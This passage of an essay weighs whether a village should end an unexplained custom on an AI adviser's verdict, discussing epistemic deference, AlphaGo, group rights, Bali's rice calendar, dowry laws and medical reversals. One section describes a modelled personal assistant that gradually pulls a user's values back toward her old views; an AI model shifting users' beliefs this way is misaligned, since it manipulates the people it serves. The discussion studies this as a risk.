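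But the villagers with the rule know something their neighbours don't, which is that several generations lived with it and did not give it up. Asking whether the neighbours would adopt the rule leaves out this evidence, which is what the two sides disagree about. The answer therefore depends on how much a custom's survival counts in its favour. Elster's and Singh's arguments suggest that it counts for little, though probably more than nothing. The question is still a fair check on anyone who claims to rely on that evidence. If the official told the neighbours that the next village had closed its well for two centuries, they might become curious, but they would probably ask whether its water was any better.

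Bostrom and Ord's test also does not strictly cover this question, because a village either has a rule or does not. They warn, too, that the test becomes less definite when the proposed change is very large, and ending the closure is the largest possible reduction. The test is therefore a stronger argument against villagers who refuse even to try a shorter closure than against those who refuse to end the closure entirely.

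Bostrom and Ord also have an extended version, the double reversal test, which is meant to account for transition costs and risk. They ask people to imagine that a natural event pushes the quantity one way, people act to restore it, and the natural event then goes away. If it would then be wrong to undo the action, there is a strong case for taking the same action now.

For the well, the quantity could be the number of days a year people can draw water, about 335. Suppose spring floods begin to foul the well for a month every year, and the village restores its 335 days by opening the well after harvest. Forty years later the floods stop. Probably no one would then propose closing the well after harvest again, so by the test the village should open it after harvest now.

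But if the closed month is useful because it rests the well, then in this story the floods had been resting it every spring. Once the floods stopped, the well would get no rest, and villagers who saw no reason to close it again would be making a serious mistake. The test can show people that they are attached to what they have, but not that a custom affects the water in a way they don't know about.

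### What an AI adviser adds

A villager knows one village well, but a language model has read accounts of thousands, including some descriptions of closed seasons, grazing dates, fasts and taboos, and the reasons people later discovered for some of them. Bentham and Mill had no such adviser. If a model that can usually recognise the purpose of such rules finds none for a particular custom, that is stronger evidence that the custom has no purpose than an official's failure to find one. How much stronger depends on the model's miss rate (how often it answers "no purpose" about customs that have one), which researchers can measure.

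A model also has no personal stake in the custom, since it owns no goats and has no neighbours to offend. Bentham would have valued that, because he thought people defend old rules mostly when they profit from them. The company that trained the model has its own interests, but hardly any in whether one well is opened. The wording of the office's letter is more likely to bias the advice, since the office may have wanted the complaints to stop.

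People need not reject an AI's advice just because they can't tell how it reached it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera (2026) distinguish opaque systems that a user lacks the skill or time to understand from those that nobody could fully understand. They think large language models are opaque in both ways, but argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the system does. In one of their examples, a security service's threat-detection system flags an unarmed person, and nobody can tell why. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing.

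Their argument is mostly about soldiers, though they expect it to apply to other fields with some changes. The well requires one large change. The operator could correct the system because the video showed whether the person had a weapon, but no villager can tell by looking at the well that the rule has no purpose. When people cannot check an individual answer, they have to rely on how accurate the adviser was on earlier questions whose answers they now know.

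### Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have departed from traditional advice after seeing opaque programs with superb records play differently. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, and by 2016 players had been handing down advice about it for many centuries. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Later programs were even stronger, and they often invaded the corner early. Teachers had told generations of pupils to avoid this move because they thought it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, but professionals began to play it too.

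Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to estimate the quality of more than five million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Human play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that had not been recorded before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. The study is less independent than it might be because a program rated the moves, but such programs also beat the best human players, and the results of those games are undisputed.

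So experts who had spent their lives in a tradition were right to abandon some of it on the advice of a machine they could not question. This is about the best precedent available for acting on the AI's verdict about the well.

Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules define success and players know within hours who won. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every defeat. A professional who tries the early corner invasion and loses can go back to the old opening the next day. At the well, the damage might take years to appear, and the herders and the poorer households might not agree on what counts as damage. The village has only one upper well to try things on, and bad water would hurt people who never agreed to the experiment.

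The Go teachers had also given a reason for their advice, so players could examine that reason once the programs' play cast doubt on it. Winning with the new move was enough to show it was good, and nobody had to prove that the old advice had never helped anyone.

### Should the verdict replace the villagers' own judgement?

Even if an AI had an impressive record on customs, people would still have to decide how to use its answers. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange treats this as a question about epistemic authority. Roughly, an adviser is an authority for someone on a subject if it is in a much better position to know about that subject and can help that person learn about it, and the person correctly recognises this. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify.

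He then sets out the view, which he calls AI preemptionism, that a user should let such a system's answer replace the user's own reasons for and against. It adapts a view that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities. Its main support is the track-record argument, which is that if an adviser is reliably better than you, mixing your own opinion into its answers will tend to make the result worse.

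Suppose, for illustration, that an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90 times in 100, an office does so 70 times, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 27 of these (0.9 × 0.3) and the office in 7 (0.1 × 0.7). If the office overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, it would get 70 answers right instead of 90. Overruling the AI would improve on 90 only if more than half of the answers the office overruled were wrong.

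Preemptionism, the view that an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons, looks especially attractive in the case of the well. Lange notes that it appeals most when the layperson has no reasons to begin with, and the villagers say they don't know what the closure does. They would therefore seem to have no reasons for the AI's verdict to replace.

Lange still rejects preemptionism, because he thinks AI strengthens the standard objections to it. Even an excellent authority may have missed something a layperson knows, and people who have often seen an AI succeed may assume it has already considered their reasons. People can get stuck with a bad authority, and an AI's mistakes give them few warning signs, since it does not show hesitation or doubt as a human expert might. A person who replaces his own reasons with an unexplained answer is also left with no reasons he understands.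 Lange's example is a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it, and then stops thinking about the case.

The most serious worry about the well seems to be missing facts. If the office tells the villagers that a very capable AI has looked into the matter, an old shepherd who remembers the water failing one October may assume the AI already has this information and keep quiet.

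Lange proposes a total-evidence view in place of preemptionism. The user treats the AI's answer as a strong reason and adds it to any other reasons. Users still defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage over them. They withhold or reconsider that deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

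Lange's default applies only to systems that have been accurate in the domain over a sustained period, are still being checked, and give users some way to notice when an exception applies. He thinks few current systems meet these requirements, though some, such as narrow medical-imaging systems, come close. An office that consults a general language model about a well usually has much less evidence, perhaps only that the model has been helpful with other things.

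### The four conditions at the well

No one has validated AI judgments about the purposes of unexplained customs, and doing so would be hard because once somebody has established what a custom does, its function is no longer unknown. But the verdict includes smaller claims that may fall within a validated domain. A model with a good record in hydrology might deserve a lot of trust when it estimates how fast the well refills after harvest. The office could defer to that estimate and treat the model's conclusion that the rule does nothing as a guess.

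The office should look for evidence that the AI makes errors that would matter here. If its verdict changes with the wording of the question, that is a good reason not to defer to it. Another would be a habit of overlooking social effects, as the Hawthorne researchers did. A model might repeat that mistake in every village without any case exposing it.

**Conflicting authority.** If a second model or a hydrologist who knows the district disagrees with the AI's verdict, Lange's condition clearly applies. Defenders of the closed month might add that the custom's long survival also counts as an authority. In Burke's terms, it holds the experience of many people over many years, which seems at least comparable to one model's judgment.

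If an image classifier can be an authority, a custom cannot be ruled out just because it has no beliefs. Lange leans towards the view that an authority needs a superior position and reliability, but not necessarily beliefs, which is why he can count AI systems as authorities.

Nobody knows how often old, unexplained customs benefit the people who keep them, so there is no basis for calling survival "comparably reliable". A useless rule can also survive because people are afraid to break it. A single long-lived rule is therefore better treated as evidence than as an authority. Many independent cases could come closer to being an authority. If thirty villages in the same hills, speaking different languages and with no shared history, all closed their slow-filling wells after harvest, it would be reasonable to weigh their practice against the AI's opinion, and perhaps to prefer it.

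**Reasons the AI did not consider.** Much of what matters about a village well is not written down, so this condition will often apply. The shepherd's memory is one such reason, and the rule's age may be another if the model never addressed it. Lange suggests either giving such reasons to the AI and asking again, or weighing them against its answer oneself. The office could easily do both.

But the condition protects only people who have a reason to offer. When a custom's function is unknown, the decisive fact may be one that no villager has noticed, such as a slow seepage that stops when the well stands full for a month. The villagers can't tell the model about it, and on Lange's view their silence would count in favour of deferring. His conditions are better suited to a doctor who sees something on the patient that the scanner missed than to a village that has no reason to offer.

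### Acting without deferring

Lange's view is about what to believe, but the village also has to decide what to do. If the village declines to defer to the AI and keeps the well closed, households will still spend forty hours on the path each autumn.

Supporters of the AI's advice can therefore drop the claim that the AI is an authority and keep most of their case. The closure's burden is still certain and its benefit is still a guess, its age is weak evidence, the office can check several of the model's claims about the water, and the closed month would be easy to reinstate. This seems to be the best form of the argument, though it is much less persuasive for a custom that would be hard to restore. It is more persuasive for a custom that injures people, such as foot-binding, which Mill used as an image of what conformity does to character.

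The argument doesn't establish who should act. Mill wanted "different experiments of living", in which people try things at their own risk and others learn from the results, and he would have welcomed one household drawing water in October. But he limited this freedom to matters that do not primarily concern other people. Drawing early concerns the whole village if the closure protects the supply, but almost no one else if it does nothing, so the household would have to know what the rule does to tell whether it was free to break it.

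Mill also warned that the spirit of improvement "may aim at forcing improvements on an unwilling people". Ending the rule would not force anyone to use the well. Families who wanted to could keep walking to the other water, but if the benefit depends on nobody using the well, they could not preserve it by themselves.

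## The case that the decision belongs to the people who keep the custom

Even if the AI is right that the well's closed month does nothing, that doesn't give the district office the right to open it. A surgeon who is right about a patient's knee still has to ask before operating, and the patient can refuse even for a bad reason. People who hold the third position think the same applies to customs. The villagers no longer know the reason for the closure, and the AI's reasons are hard to check. Comparing these two problems may help someone work out what the closure does, but not who has the right to end it.

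Some supporters of this position argue that a custom can have value apart from its use. Others argue that people have a right to keep their customs, whatever those customs are worth.

### Valuing a custom apart from its use

G. A. Cohen, the Marxist philosopher who thought Elster asked for too much, also wrote an influential defence of existing things. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something of greater value. *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, illustrates this with a story in which Michelangelo has carved his David from a unique material and then realises that he could break it up to make an even better statue of Eve. On Cohen's view he should leave David alone, although everyone agrees that Eve would be better.

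Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, sets out Cohen's three grounds for the bias. First, a valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is, not only as a container for value. Second, people also value things because of their own connection with them, as a bride may keep a wedding dress that she could easily replace with a finer one. Third, people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. The second ground seems to fit the well best. Some villagers may care about the closed month because they walked that path with their grandparents, and a better custom from another village would be no substitute.

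Bader writes the bias as an amount, Δ(x), that counts in favour of an existing thing x, so that people should replace it with y only if y − x > Δ(x). If the closed month were worth 10 to the village and the bias were 3, an arrangement worth 12 would be better but would not justify the change, while one worth 14 would justify it. Cohen thinks people should regret what they gave up even when the change is justified.

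Nobody can fill in these numbers for the well, and Cohen declined to say how heavily the bias should weigh in practice. He thought philosophers should find out which considerations matter and leave others to decide how much each one counts. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that comparing one value with another is philosophical work too. The village needs somebody to make that comparison, since Cohen's argument alone can't show whether forty hours of carrying outweigh an attachment.

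The argument also applies only to things that have value, so it gives no reason to keep the closed month if that is a leftover nobody cares about. Bader suggests that, by Cohen's reasoning, people should also be biased towards getting rid of bad things, even in exchange for something slightly worse. A series of such exchanges, each of which looked like an improvement, could leave people in misery. Bader means this as a problem for Cohen, but it is also a warning to anyone who hates a custom so much that they never ask what will follow it.

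A useless rule might still qualify on a different version of the argument. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, holds that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, including things of roughly neutral value, and that losing them is painful. He thinks this habit is worth having in moderation, because someone always looking for improvements may be less happy than someone content with what they have. His account also allows that some attachments are excessive. On this version, the villagers could have a good reason to keep the closure even if they fully agreed with the AI's finding.

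Studying the water would not tell the AI why the villagers keep the rule. It would have to ask them, and their answers would probably differ, because some households may love the rule and others may be tired of it.

### A right to practise customs

Pugh and colleagues mention another explanation for the wedding dress, that other people should leave it alone because it belongs to the bride. They don't adopt this explanation, and Cohen had criticised the idea of self-ownership behind many rights of this kind. But it would help defenders of customs, because people can have a right to keep something without proving that it is good.

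Article 11 of the United Nations General Assembly's *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) recognises their "right to practise and revitalize their cultural traditions and customs". It does not require a custom to be useful, or its keepers to explain it. The word "revitalize" extends the right to lapsed customs, which nobody could revive under the common law Blackstone described.

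Article 19 applies more directly to the office. It requires states to seek the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples, by consulting the bodies that represent them, before passing laws or taking administrative measures that may affect them. A study for the UN Human Rights Council treats this as covering legislation as well as projects such as mines. An order to open the well would be an administrative measure. The AI's advice could help the villagers give informed consent, provided the office also told them what the model could not check. Telling them that "the experts" had settled the matter would make their consent less informed.

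The Declaration is not a treaty, however, and it concerns indigenous peoples, whereas nothing in the well example makes the villagers indigenous. How far the argument extends to them depends on the reasons behind it. The General Assembly's preamble refers to colonisation and the loss of lands, which may have no parallel in a village that belongs to the country's majority. But it also expresses the conviction that peoples who control the developments affecting them can develop according to their own aspirations and needs. That reason applies to almost any community, though less strongly where members already have a fair share in making the wider law. (San Francisco, for instance, put AI-assisted repeals to a vote.)

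The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples limits the right to keep customs. Article 34 protects distinctive customs "in accordance with international human rights standards", Article 44 guarantees every right in the Declaration equally to men and women, and Article 46 allows restrictions that are strictly necessary to protect the rights of others. A custom of carrying water for a month would probably meet these conditions, but a custom of forcing girls to marry would not.

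An outsider can apply the limit without knowing what a custom is for, because the limit concerns the custom's effects on people, which are often obvious. If a custom violates someone's rights, its defenders cannot justify it by saying it might have a hidden function. The office cannot end a custom that violates no one's rights just because the AI finds no function for it.

### Who speaks for the village

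A patient who refuses surgery has to live with the bad knee, but when a village refuses to open its well, the people who decide may not be the ones who have to walk for water. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made this objection to group rights in general in her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). Liberal thinkers had proposed giving minority cultures special rights to help them survive. Okin replied that many of these cultures control women closely, and that group rights can strengthen the men who control those women. Spinner-Halev finds part of this persuasive and adds that group rights are often, in practice, rights for the group's particular leaders.

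Suppose a meeting of household heads, nearly all of them men, votes to keep the well's closed month, while their daughters and daughters-in-law carry the water. The office could truthfully report that the village had decided, even though the women who do this work had no part in the decision.

Letting women into the meeting might not be enough. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin explains why older women may defend a custom that has restricted them. It is hard to question something that shaped one's whole life, and women who have lived under a custom may need to impose it on the young. An older woman's standing can also depend on having raised children who follow the rules. A grandmother who has carried water for fifty autumns might therefore be the closure's strongest supporter. Okin wanted independent discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights, and she thought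 the young women's views were especially important.

Okin's critics objected to different parts of this. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agrees that respect for a culture can never be unconditional, which is close to the limit in Article 34. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, complains that recruiting young women against their elders smacks of "divide and rule". He adds that minority activists have long debated these matters among themselves, and that liberal ideas are not foreign to them. Okin answered that these activists were exactly the people she wanted others to hear.

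Other critics thought Okin was hostile to minority cultures as such. One reply, *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, centers on her remark that women in some patriarchal minorities might be much better off if their culture became extinct. Okin denied wanting to extinguish any culture. She said that she opposed special rights meant to guarantee a culture's survival, and that whether a culture changes or dies out usually depends most on its members exercising their individual rights.

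The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom Okin had criticised, distinguishes two kinds of group right. Teaching notes from Rowan University, *Okin, Is Multiculturalism Bad For Women?*, describe the first as internal restrictions, which a group claims against its own members. The second protects the group from outsiders, and Kymlicka holds that it need not threaten members' freedom. In the case of the well, the village could refuse an order from the district office without gaining any right to punish a household that argues for change. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, thinks defenders of cultural rights describe them too favourably, because a culture also constrains its own members. If the village keeps the office out, a daughter who is reluctant to follow the custom can't turn to it for help against her neighbours.

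Okin's objection defeats the claim that the decision belongs to whoever speaks for the village, but not the claim that it belongs to the people who keep the custom, as long as they include those who do the work. The office then has much more to find out. Okin's own remedy also has a weakness, because she thought that women in a patriarchal religion who considered themselves equal in dignity to men would be seriously deluded. Someone who believes that can ask the young women what they want and still discount their answer if they want to keep the custom.

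### The same question from three people

Whether to abolish a custom depends partly on who has the standing to decide. If a ministry, a villager and a daughter each ask an AI whether the closed month has any purpose, and it gives them all the same advice, it has ignored their different standing.

The ministry has the power to end the rule but neither keeps the custom nor carries the water, so on this view it has the weakest claim to decide. The AI can still give the ministry facts, such as how fast the well probably refills, and say that it can find no purpose for the rule. But instead of advising the ministry to abolish the rule by order, it should recommend taking the findings to the village, talking to the water carriers without the household heads present, and getting agreement before changing anything. If the ministry is asking because residents complained, it matters which residents.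 If a town downstream depends on the same water, the ministry has standing on the town's behalf, but only on that point.

A villager who is tired of carrying water belongs to the group that should decide, but he is only one member of it. The AI can give him its whole verdict, including its recommendation, because he will have to persuade neighbours who know him and the well. It could also help him write a speech for the meeting or plan how to measure the water. It should not tell him that the verdict entitles him to draw water in October, because his neighbours would share any harm to the supply. It should give as much help to a neighbour who wants to defend the rule.

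The daughter is nineteen, and her father sends her for the water every day. She may care less about the village's rules than about whether she has to go. She probably does more of the work and has less say than either of the others, so on Okin's argument the village is most likely to overlook her. The AI owes her an honest answer and should not invent a purpose for the custom to keep the peace at home. It should treat the choice to comply or refuse as hers and talk through what refusing might bring, including her father's anger and years of gossip. It might also ask whether an aunt or a friend has already stopped following the custom. A confident verdict is riskier for her than for the ministry because she will face the consequences herself if she acts on it.

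If her family were pressing her to marry, the custom's function would hardly matter. The AI should help her find safety and legal advice without first working out what the custom does for the group.

All three could type the same sentence, and the AI often can't tell who typed it. An official could write as a villager, or the father as his daughter, to see what answer she would get. So it seems best for the AI to give everyone the same finding and vary only how it helps them act on it. When it matters who is asking, the AI can ask what the person intends to do.

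### An AI that helps dissenters

Bhabha's worry about "divide and rule" applies again when a foreign company makes the young woman's adviser. A village might reasonably resent a machine that supplied its children with arguments every evening. But Kymlicka's distinction seems to answer most of this worry, because a group's right to refuse outside orders doesn't include a right to stop its members from seeking outside advice, such as an AI's answer to a daughter's question. *Gender and Justice* describes disputes within minority groups over membership rules and arranged marriage, and people seem to disagree most about the norms of their own culture. Helping a dissenter therefore often means helping one side of an argument the group is already having. The AI would help the young woman better by pointing her to people in her own community who have made her case in terms her neighbours would recognise.

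An AI can also hold a dissenter back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose personal assistants learn their values and then influence them. At each step the assistant shifts the user's values by α(M − V), where V is her current values, M is the assistant's estimate of them and α is the strength of its influence. The estimate also moves towards her values, at a rate λ. The paper warns that an influence of fixed strength can leave individuals and groups stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has yet observed them in a village.

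On a scale from 0 to 1, the daughter's support for the rule was 0.9 when her assistant learned her view years ago, and it has since dropped to 0.3. If α and λ are both 0.1 and nothing else influences her, one step raises her support to 0.36 and lowers the assistant's estimate of it to 0.84. Over many steps both approach 0.6, which reverses half of her change of mind without her hearing a single new argument for the closed month. The assistant could avoid much of this by asking her from time to time what she thinks and giving her latest answer far more weight than her old ones.

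## What happened when customs judged useless were removed

Reformers were ending customs they saw no use in long before they could ask an AI about them, and some of those reforms are documented. The more often such removals went badly, the more reason the village has to fear opening its well and to doubt a confident verdict. No recorded case matches the well exactly. The people who kept these customs could usually give some reason for them, and several reformers objected that a custom hurt people, which is a better reason to abolish it than having no visible use.

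### Bali's rice calendar

Farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali grow rice on terraces flooded from rivers and springs. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak, and a temple stands wherever a weir sends river water into a canal. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo about the anthropologist Stephen Lansing's research, describes how farmers met at these temples to agree when each group would flood and plant. Priests set the irrigation dates after consulting the farmers, and neighbouring fields then lay fallow at the same time.

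In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed its growing population, and it adopted the Green Revolution's combination of high-yielding varieties, fertiliser and pesticide. Western specialists dismissed the temple calendar as a "rice cult", according to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article, and the provincial government required farmers to abandon it and plant fast-maturing rice as often as they could. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* describes the new rules as requiring a new crop immediately after each harvest. Planners thought the temples had only a religious role, so they expected that ignoring them would not reduce the rice harvest.

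After Balinese farmers abandoned the old calendar, harvests rose steeply at first. Within a few years, water ran severely short and pests multiplied as never before. District offices reported "chaos in the water-scheduling system", and farmers lost thousands of tons of rice. Some farmers asked to return to the old calendar, but experts at the Bali Irrigation Project attributed this to religious conservatism or resistance to change. A trial that ended after the first good harvests would have favoured the reform. The village would likewise learn little from leaving its well open for one trouble-free autumn if the damage took five years to appear.

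Lansing had come to Bali to study temples, and the farmers kept telling him about their rice. He came to think the calendar balanced the need to share water against the need to control pests. Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that if every farmer plants at once, there may not be enough water, especially for those farthest from the source. If they stagger their planting, the water goes further, but pests can move from one newly planted field to the next all year. Farmers can starve the pests only by leaving a large area empty at the same time.

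Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer tested this idea in a computer simulation of 172 subaks along two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu, published in 1993. According to Wei and colleagues, Kremer first worked out how rainfall turned into river flow in each of 12 catchment basins. He then placed every subak on the network of rivers, weirs and temples, and entered its size and crops, as well as how fast pests breed and how far they spread. Month by month, the program calculated river flow, water demand, rice growth and pest numbers, and used these to predict harvests. To check the simulation, he entered the real rainfall and the schedule each subak had followed, then compared the predicted harvests with the real ones. Wei and colleagues consider the match good.

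He then held the weather and other conditions constant and varied how far the subaks coordinated their planting. The researchers compared seven arrangements, from one schedule for all 172 subaks to a different schedule for each. Independent planting produced an average of 4.9 tons of rice per hectare. A single schedule for the whole watershed kept pests down but left too little water. Yields were highest when subaks planted in the clusters that the temples had organised. The Boston Globe article reports that in the simulation pests eventually destroyed up to 100 percent of the crop under independent planting, but given the 4.9-ton average, that can only describe the worst places or years.

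In a further experiment, Lansing and Kremer removed the temples from their simulation. Each simulated subak began with its own schedule and every year copied whichever neighbour had harvested most the year before. The average harvest rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tons per hectare, and the final pattern closely resembled the real temple calendar. This partly meets Elster's demand for a mechanism. Farmers who knew nothing about insect life cycles could have arrived at the calendar by copying a successful neighbour, though the experiment does not prove that Balinese farmers did so.

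Other evidence supports the same mechanism. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Upstream farmers worried more about pests, and downstream farmers about water. Upstream farmers could take all the water they liked, but to control pests they needed their downstream neighbours to leave their fields fallow at the same time, so they had a reason to share water. Wei and colleagues also cite field data in which pests destroyed about 1 percent of the crop where farmers coordinated their harvests and more than 50 percent where they planted continually.

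The anthropologist Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin is among the critics who think Lansing fitted the evidence to his theory. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (2012), she objects to his account of irrigation as the work of farmers and commoner priests alone, and argues that lords and dynasties were involved too. If she is right, the calendar may have served the lords as well as the farmers. She also reports that Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of "confirmation bias" for excluding other explanations of the pest outbreaks from the start. Vayda pointed out that the two main insect pests after the 1960s, the green leafhopper and the brown planthopper, had been much less of a threat to Balinese rice before then.

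This could mean that the calendar had little to do with controlling those insects, as Lansing's critics can argue, or that it had been controlling them all along. We can't tell which from the history alone, because the government changed the seeds, fertiliser, pesticides, weirs and planting dates at about the same time. Pesticides, for example, can kill the insects that eat the pests. In the simulation, the temple schedule did best with both the traditional rice and the new varieties, which suggests that the dates mattered even if other changes did too. But that result depends on Kremer's assumptions about pests, and most popular accounts of the case go back to Lansing himself. It seems quite likely that the temple calendar helped the rice, but less certain how much of the lost harvest came from ending it.

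The officials eventually acknowledged that their policy had done serious harm, according to *SBE Nuggets* from the US National Science Foundation, which paid for part of Lansing's research. The Asian Development Bank, which had financed a large irrigation project on the island, also admitted its error, according to the Boston Globe article. Farmers had stopped following the planting cycles but had never given up the ceremonies, so people still met at the temples and the calendar could return. They could keep growing the new rice, and Lansing was soon helping to fit fast-growing varieties into the old schedule.

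The village has no ceremony that would preserve its closed month in the same way. But Bali may also make abolishing the closed month look more dangerous than it is, because the Balinese farmers knew what their calendar did. They told the officials that it shared out the water and controlled pests, and the officials ignored them. Listening to the farmers would have prevented most of the damage, but the villagers can't tell the district office what the closed month does.

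### Paying for brides and grooms

Reformers have attacked marriage payments in many countries, usually because they seem to treat women as property or ruin brides' parents. Bride price is paid by the groom or his family to the bride's family. Few of its critics would have looked for an effect on girls' schooling, but *Bride price and female education* (Ashraf, Bau and colleagues, 2020) found one in Indonesia. A large school-building programme there had a large positive effect on girls' schooling in ethnic groups with the custom and no effect in groups without it.

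The researchers attribute the difference to what parents could expect to receive. An educated daughter brings a higher bride price, so parents who expect one have an additional reason to send her to school. The researchers found the same pattern in Zambia, which expanded its schools in the early 2000s. Bride price could encourage girls' education there even if parents did not think of it that way, so in Merton's terms the function was latent. The daughter benefited too, although the money went to her family.

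Neither country abolished bride price, so this is only evidence about what abolition might do. Ethnic groups that pay bride price probably differ from others in ways that also affect schooling, but finding the same result in Zambia, on another continent, makes it less likely that some peculiarity of Indonesia explains it. In an early version of the paper, Ashraf, Nunn and colleagues accepted that the tradition may have significant downsides, but advised that anyone changing it should consider additional policies for girls' education. Their summary for a wider audience, *Bride & prejudice* (2016), warned that activism against bride price might do more harm than good to investment in education unless other subsidies accompanied it.

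The Indonesian effect became visible when the government built schools. Someone studying bride price in a district without a school nearby would probably have missed it. The closed month might also matter only after some future change, such as the district installing a pump that can empty the well in a day. An AI that looked only at present conditions could be right that the rule does nothing now and still give advice that the village would regret once the pump was installed.

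Dowry is a payment from the bride's family to the groom's. India's Dowry Prohibition Act of 1961 made both giving and receiving it illegal. Reformers had strong reasons for the ban, since dowry is linked to violence against wives, including murder by burning. The economics site Ideas for India describes the Act as mostly ineffective. Later amendments made it stricter, and members of a groom's family can now go to prison for up to five years.

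Economists have used the stricter law to study what happens when dowries shrink. An early draft by Calvi and Keskar (2020), *'Til Dowry Do Us Part*, confirms that the amendments reduced payments. The later version reports that women's bargaining power at home fell afterwards, fewer couples separated, and domestic violence surged, the reverse of what the reformers wanted. These results agree with a 1999 finding, cited by Ideas for India, that smaller dowries weaken a wife's position in her husband's family.

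Abolishing dowries did less harm where people attached less stigma to separation. A wife who can leave without disgrace depends less on whatever influence her dowry gave her, so the law's effect depended on another custom that it left alone. Where they could, parents responded by investing more in their daughters' education and skills, and some of that gain could take years to appear.

The result is less reliable if anything else changed for the same couples in the same years. Violence is also hard to measure, because women's willingness to report it can change along with the law. Hidden dowry payments are hard to track too, and The Hindu's *Post the prohibition of dowry* says only that people widely believe the laws curbed "at least the explicit exchange". Still, Calvi and Keskar studied an actual reform, so their study is better evidence about abolition than the work on bride price. In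 related research on poverty, they simulated abolishing dowry altogether, which has not happened in India, and found that it might increase women's risk of being poor after marriage.

None of this shows that India should have left dowry alone, since a custom can protect some wives and be the reason others die. The reasons for the reform were excellent, but it did harm because the payments had an effect that those reasons did not cover. So it would help the district office to ask what the poorer households or the daughters might lose if the rule ended, even if everyone agrees that they carry most of the water.

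### Foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to deform them for life. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the practice ended within a generation in many places. Reformers thought it cruel and backward, and some formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women whose feet were bound.

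Scholars still disagree about what footbinding did. The political scientist Gerry Mackie treats it as a convention of the marriage market, in which a girl with natural feet would have trouble finding a good husband as long as other families insisted on bound ones. On this account, no family could safely stop alone, though all of them would gain by stopping together, and the anti-footbinding societies worked because their members' sons would marry their members' daughters. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly women in rural China, give more weight to work. They argue that binding kept girls sitting still, so that they could spin and weave at home for long hours from an early age, and that the custom declined as factory-made yarn and cloth destroyed the value of what the girls made.

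If Mackie is right, the campaigns and pledges did a great deal to end the practice. If Bossen and Gates are right, families may have been giving it up because it no longer made economic sense, and the societies would often have been persuading people who were already willing to stop. Researchers could in principle test the two accounts by comparing places that had pledges with places where cheap cloth arrived early, but pledges and cheap cloth often reached the same regions in the same decades.

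Foot-binding is hard to reconcile with the view that people must understand a custom before they end it. Families dropped it, and scholars were still arguing about its function a century later. Neither answer seems to justify waiting, because the injury to the girls was certain and the benefit in each account was unnecessary or available in some other way. This case is of little help in judging the well, where the burden is forty hours of walking. It also can't serve as an example of a custom with no function, since it has one in both accounts, at least for the family that did the binding.

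### A count from medicine

Three or four striking stories can't show the village how often old practices turn out to be useless. To find out, someone would have to test many practices and count the results. Medicine has come closest, because researchers run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. It classed a result as a reversal when the practice proved no better than a lesser one, and as a reaffirmation when it proved better.

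Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They covered the first journal from 2011 to 2017 and two more from 2003 to 2017, and counted only randomized trials. They excluded an apparent reversal if a later review of several trials contradicted it. The paper does not give separate totals for practices that trials upheld and for inconclusive results.

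| Result for the established practice | One journal, 2001–2010 | Three journals, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 146 (40%) | 396 (24%) |
| Upheld | 138 (38%) | 1,229 (75%), upheld and inconclusive together |
| Inconclusive | 79 (22%) | included above |
| First reversed, then refuted by a later review | not counted | 19 (1%) |
| All tests of established practice | 363 | 1,644 |

Between a quarter and two-fifths of these tests found no advantage in a practice doctors already used. The earlier study had 146 tests with clear results against the practice and 138 with clear results for it. The later figure is less certain than it looks, because reviews combining several trials confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

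Herrera-Perez and colleagues mention wearable devices that track physical activity, which many people use to lose weight. In one trial, people who had the devices lost significantly less weight than people who did not. The devices failed even though they had a plausible purpose, users believed in them and sellers promoted them. They add that doctors abandon discredited practices slowly and with resistance. This is a reason not to treat a practice's survival as strong evidence that it is useful, since these practices continued after careful trials had found them useless.

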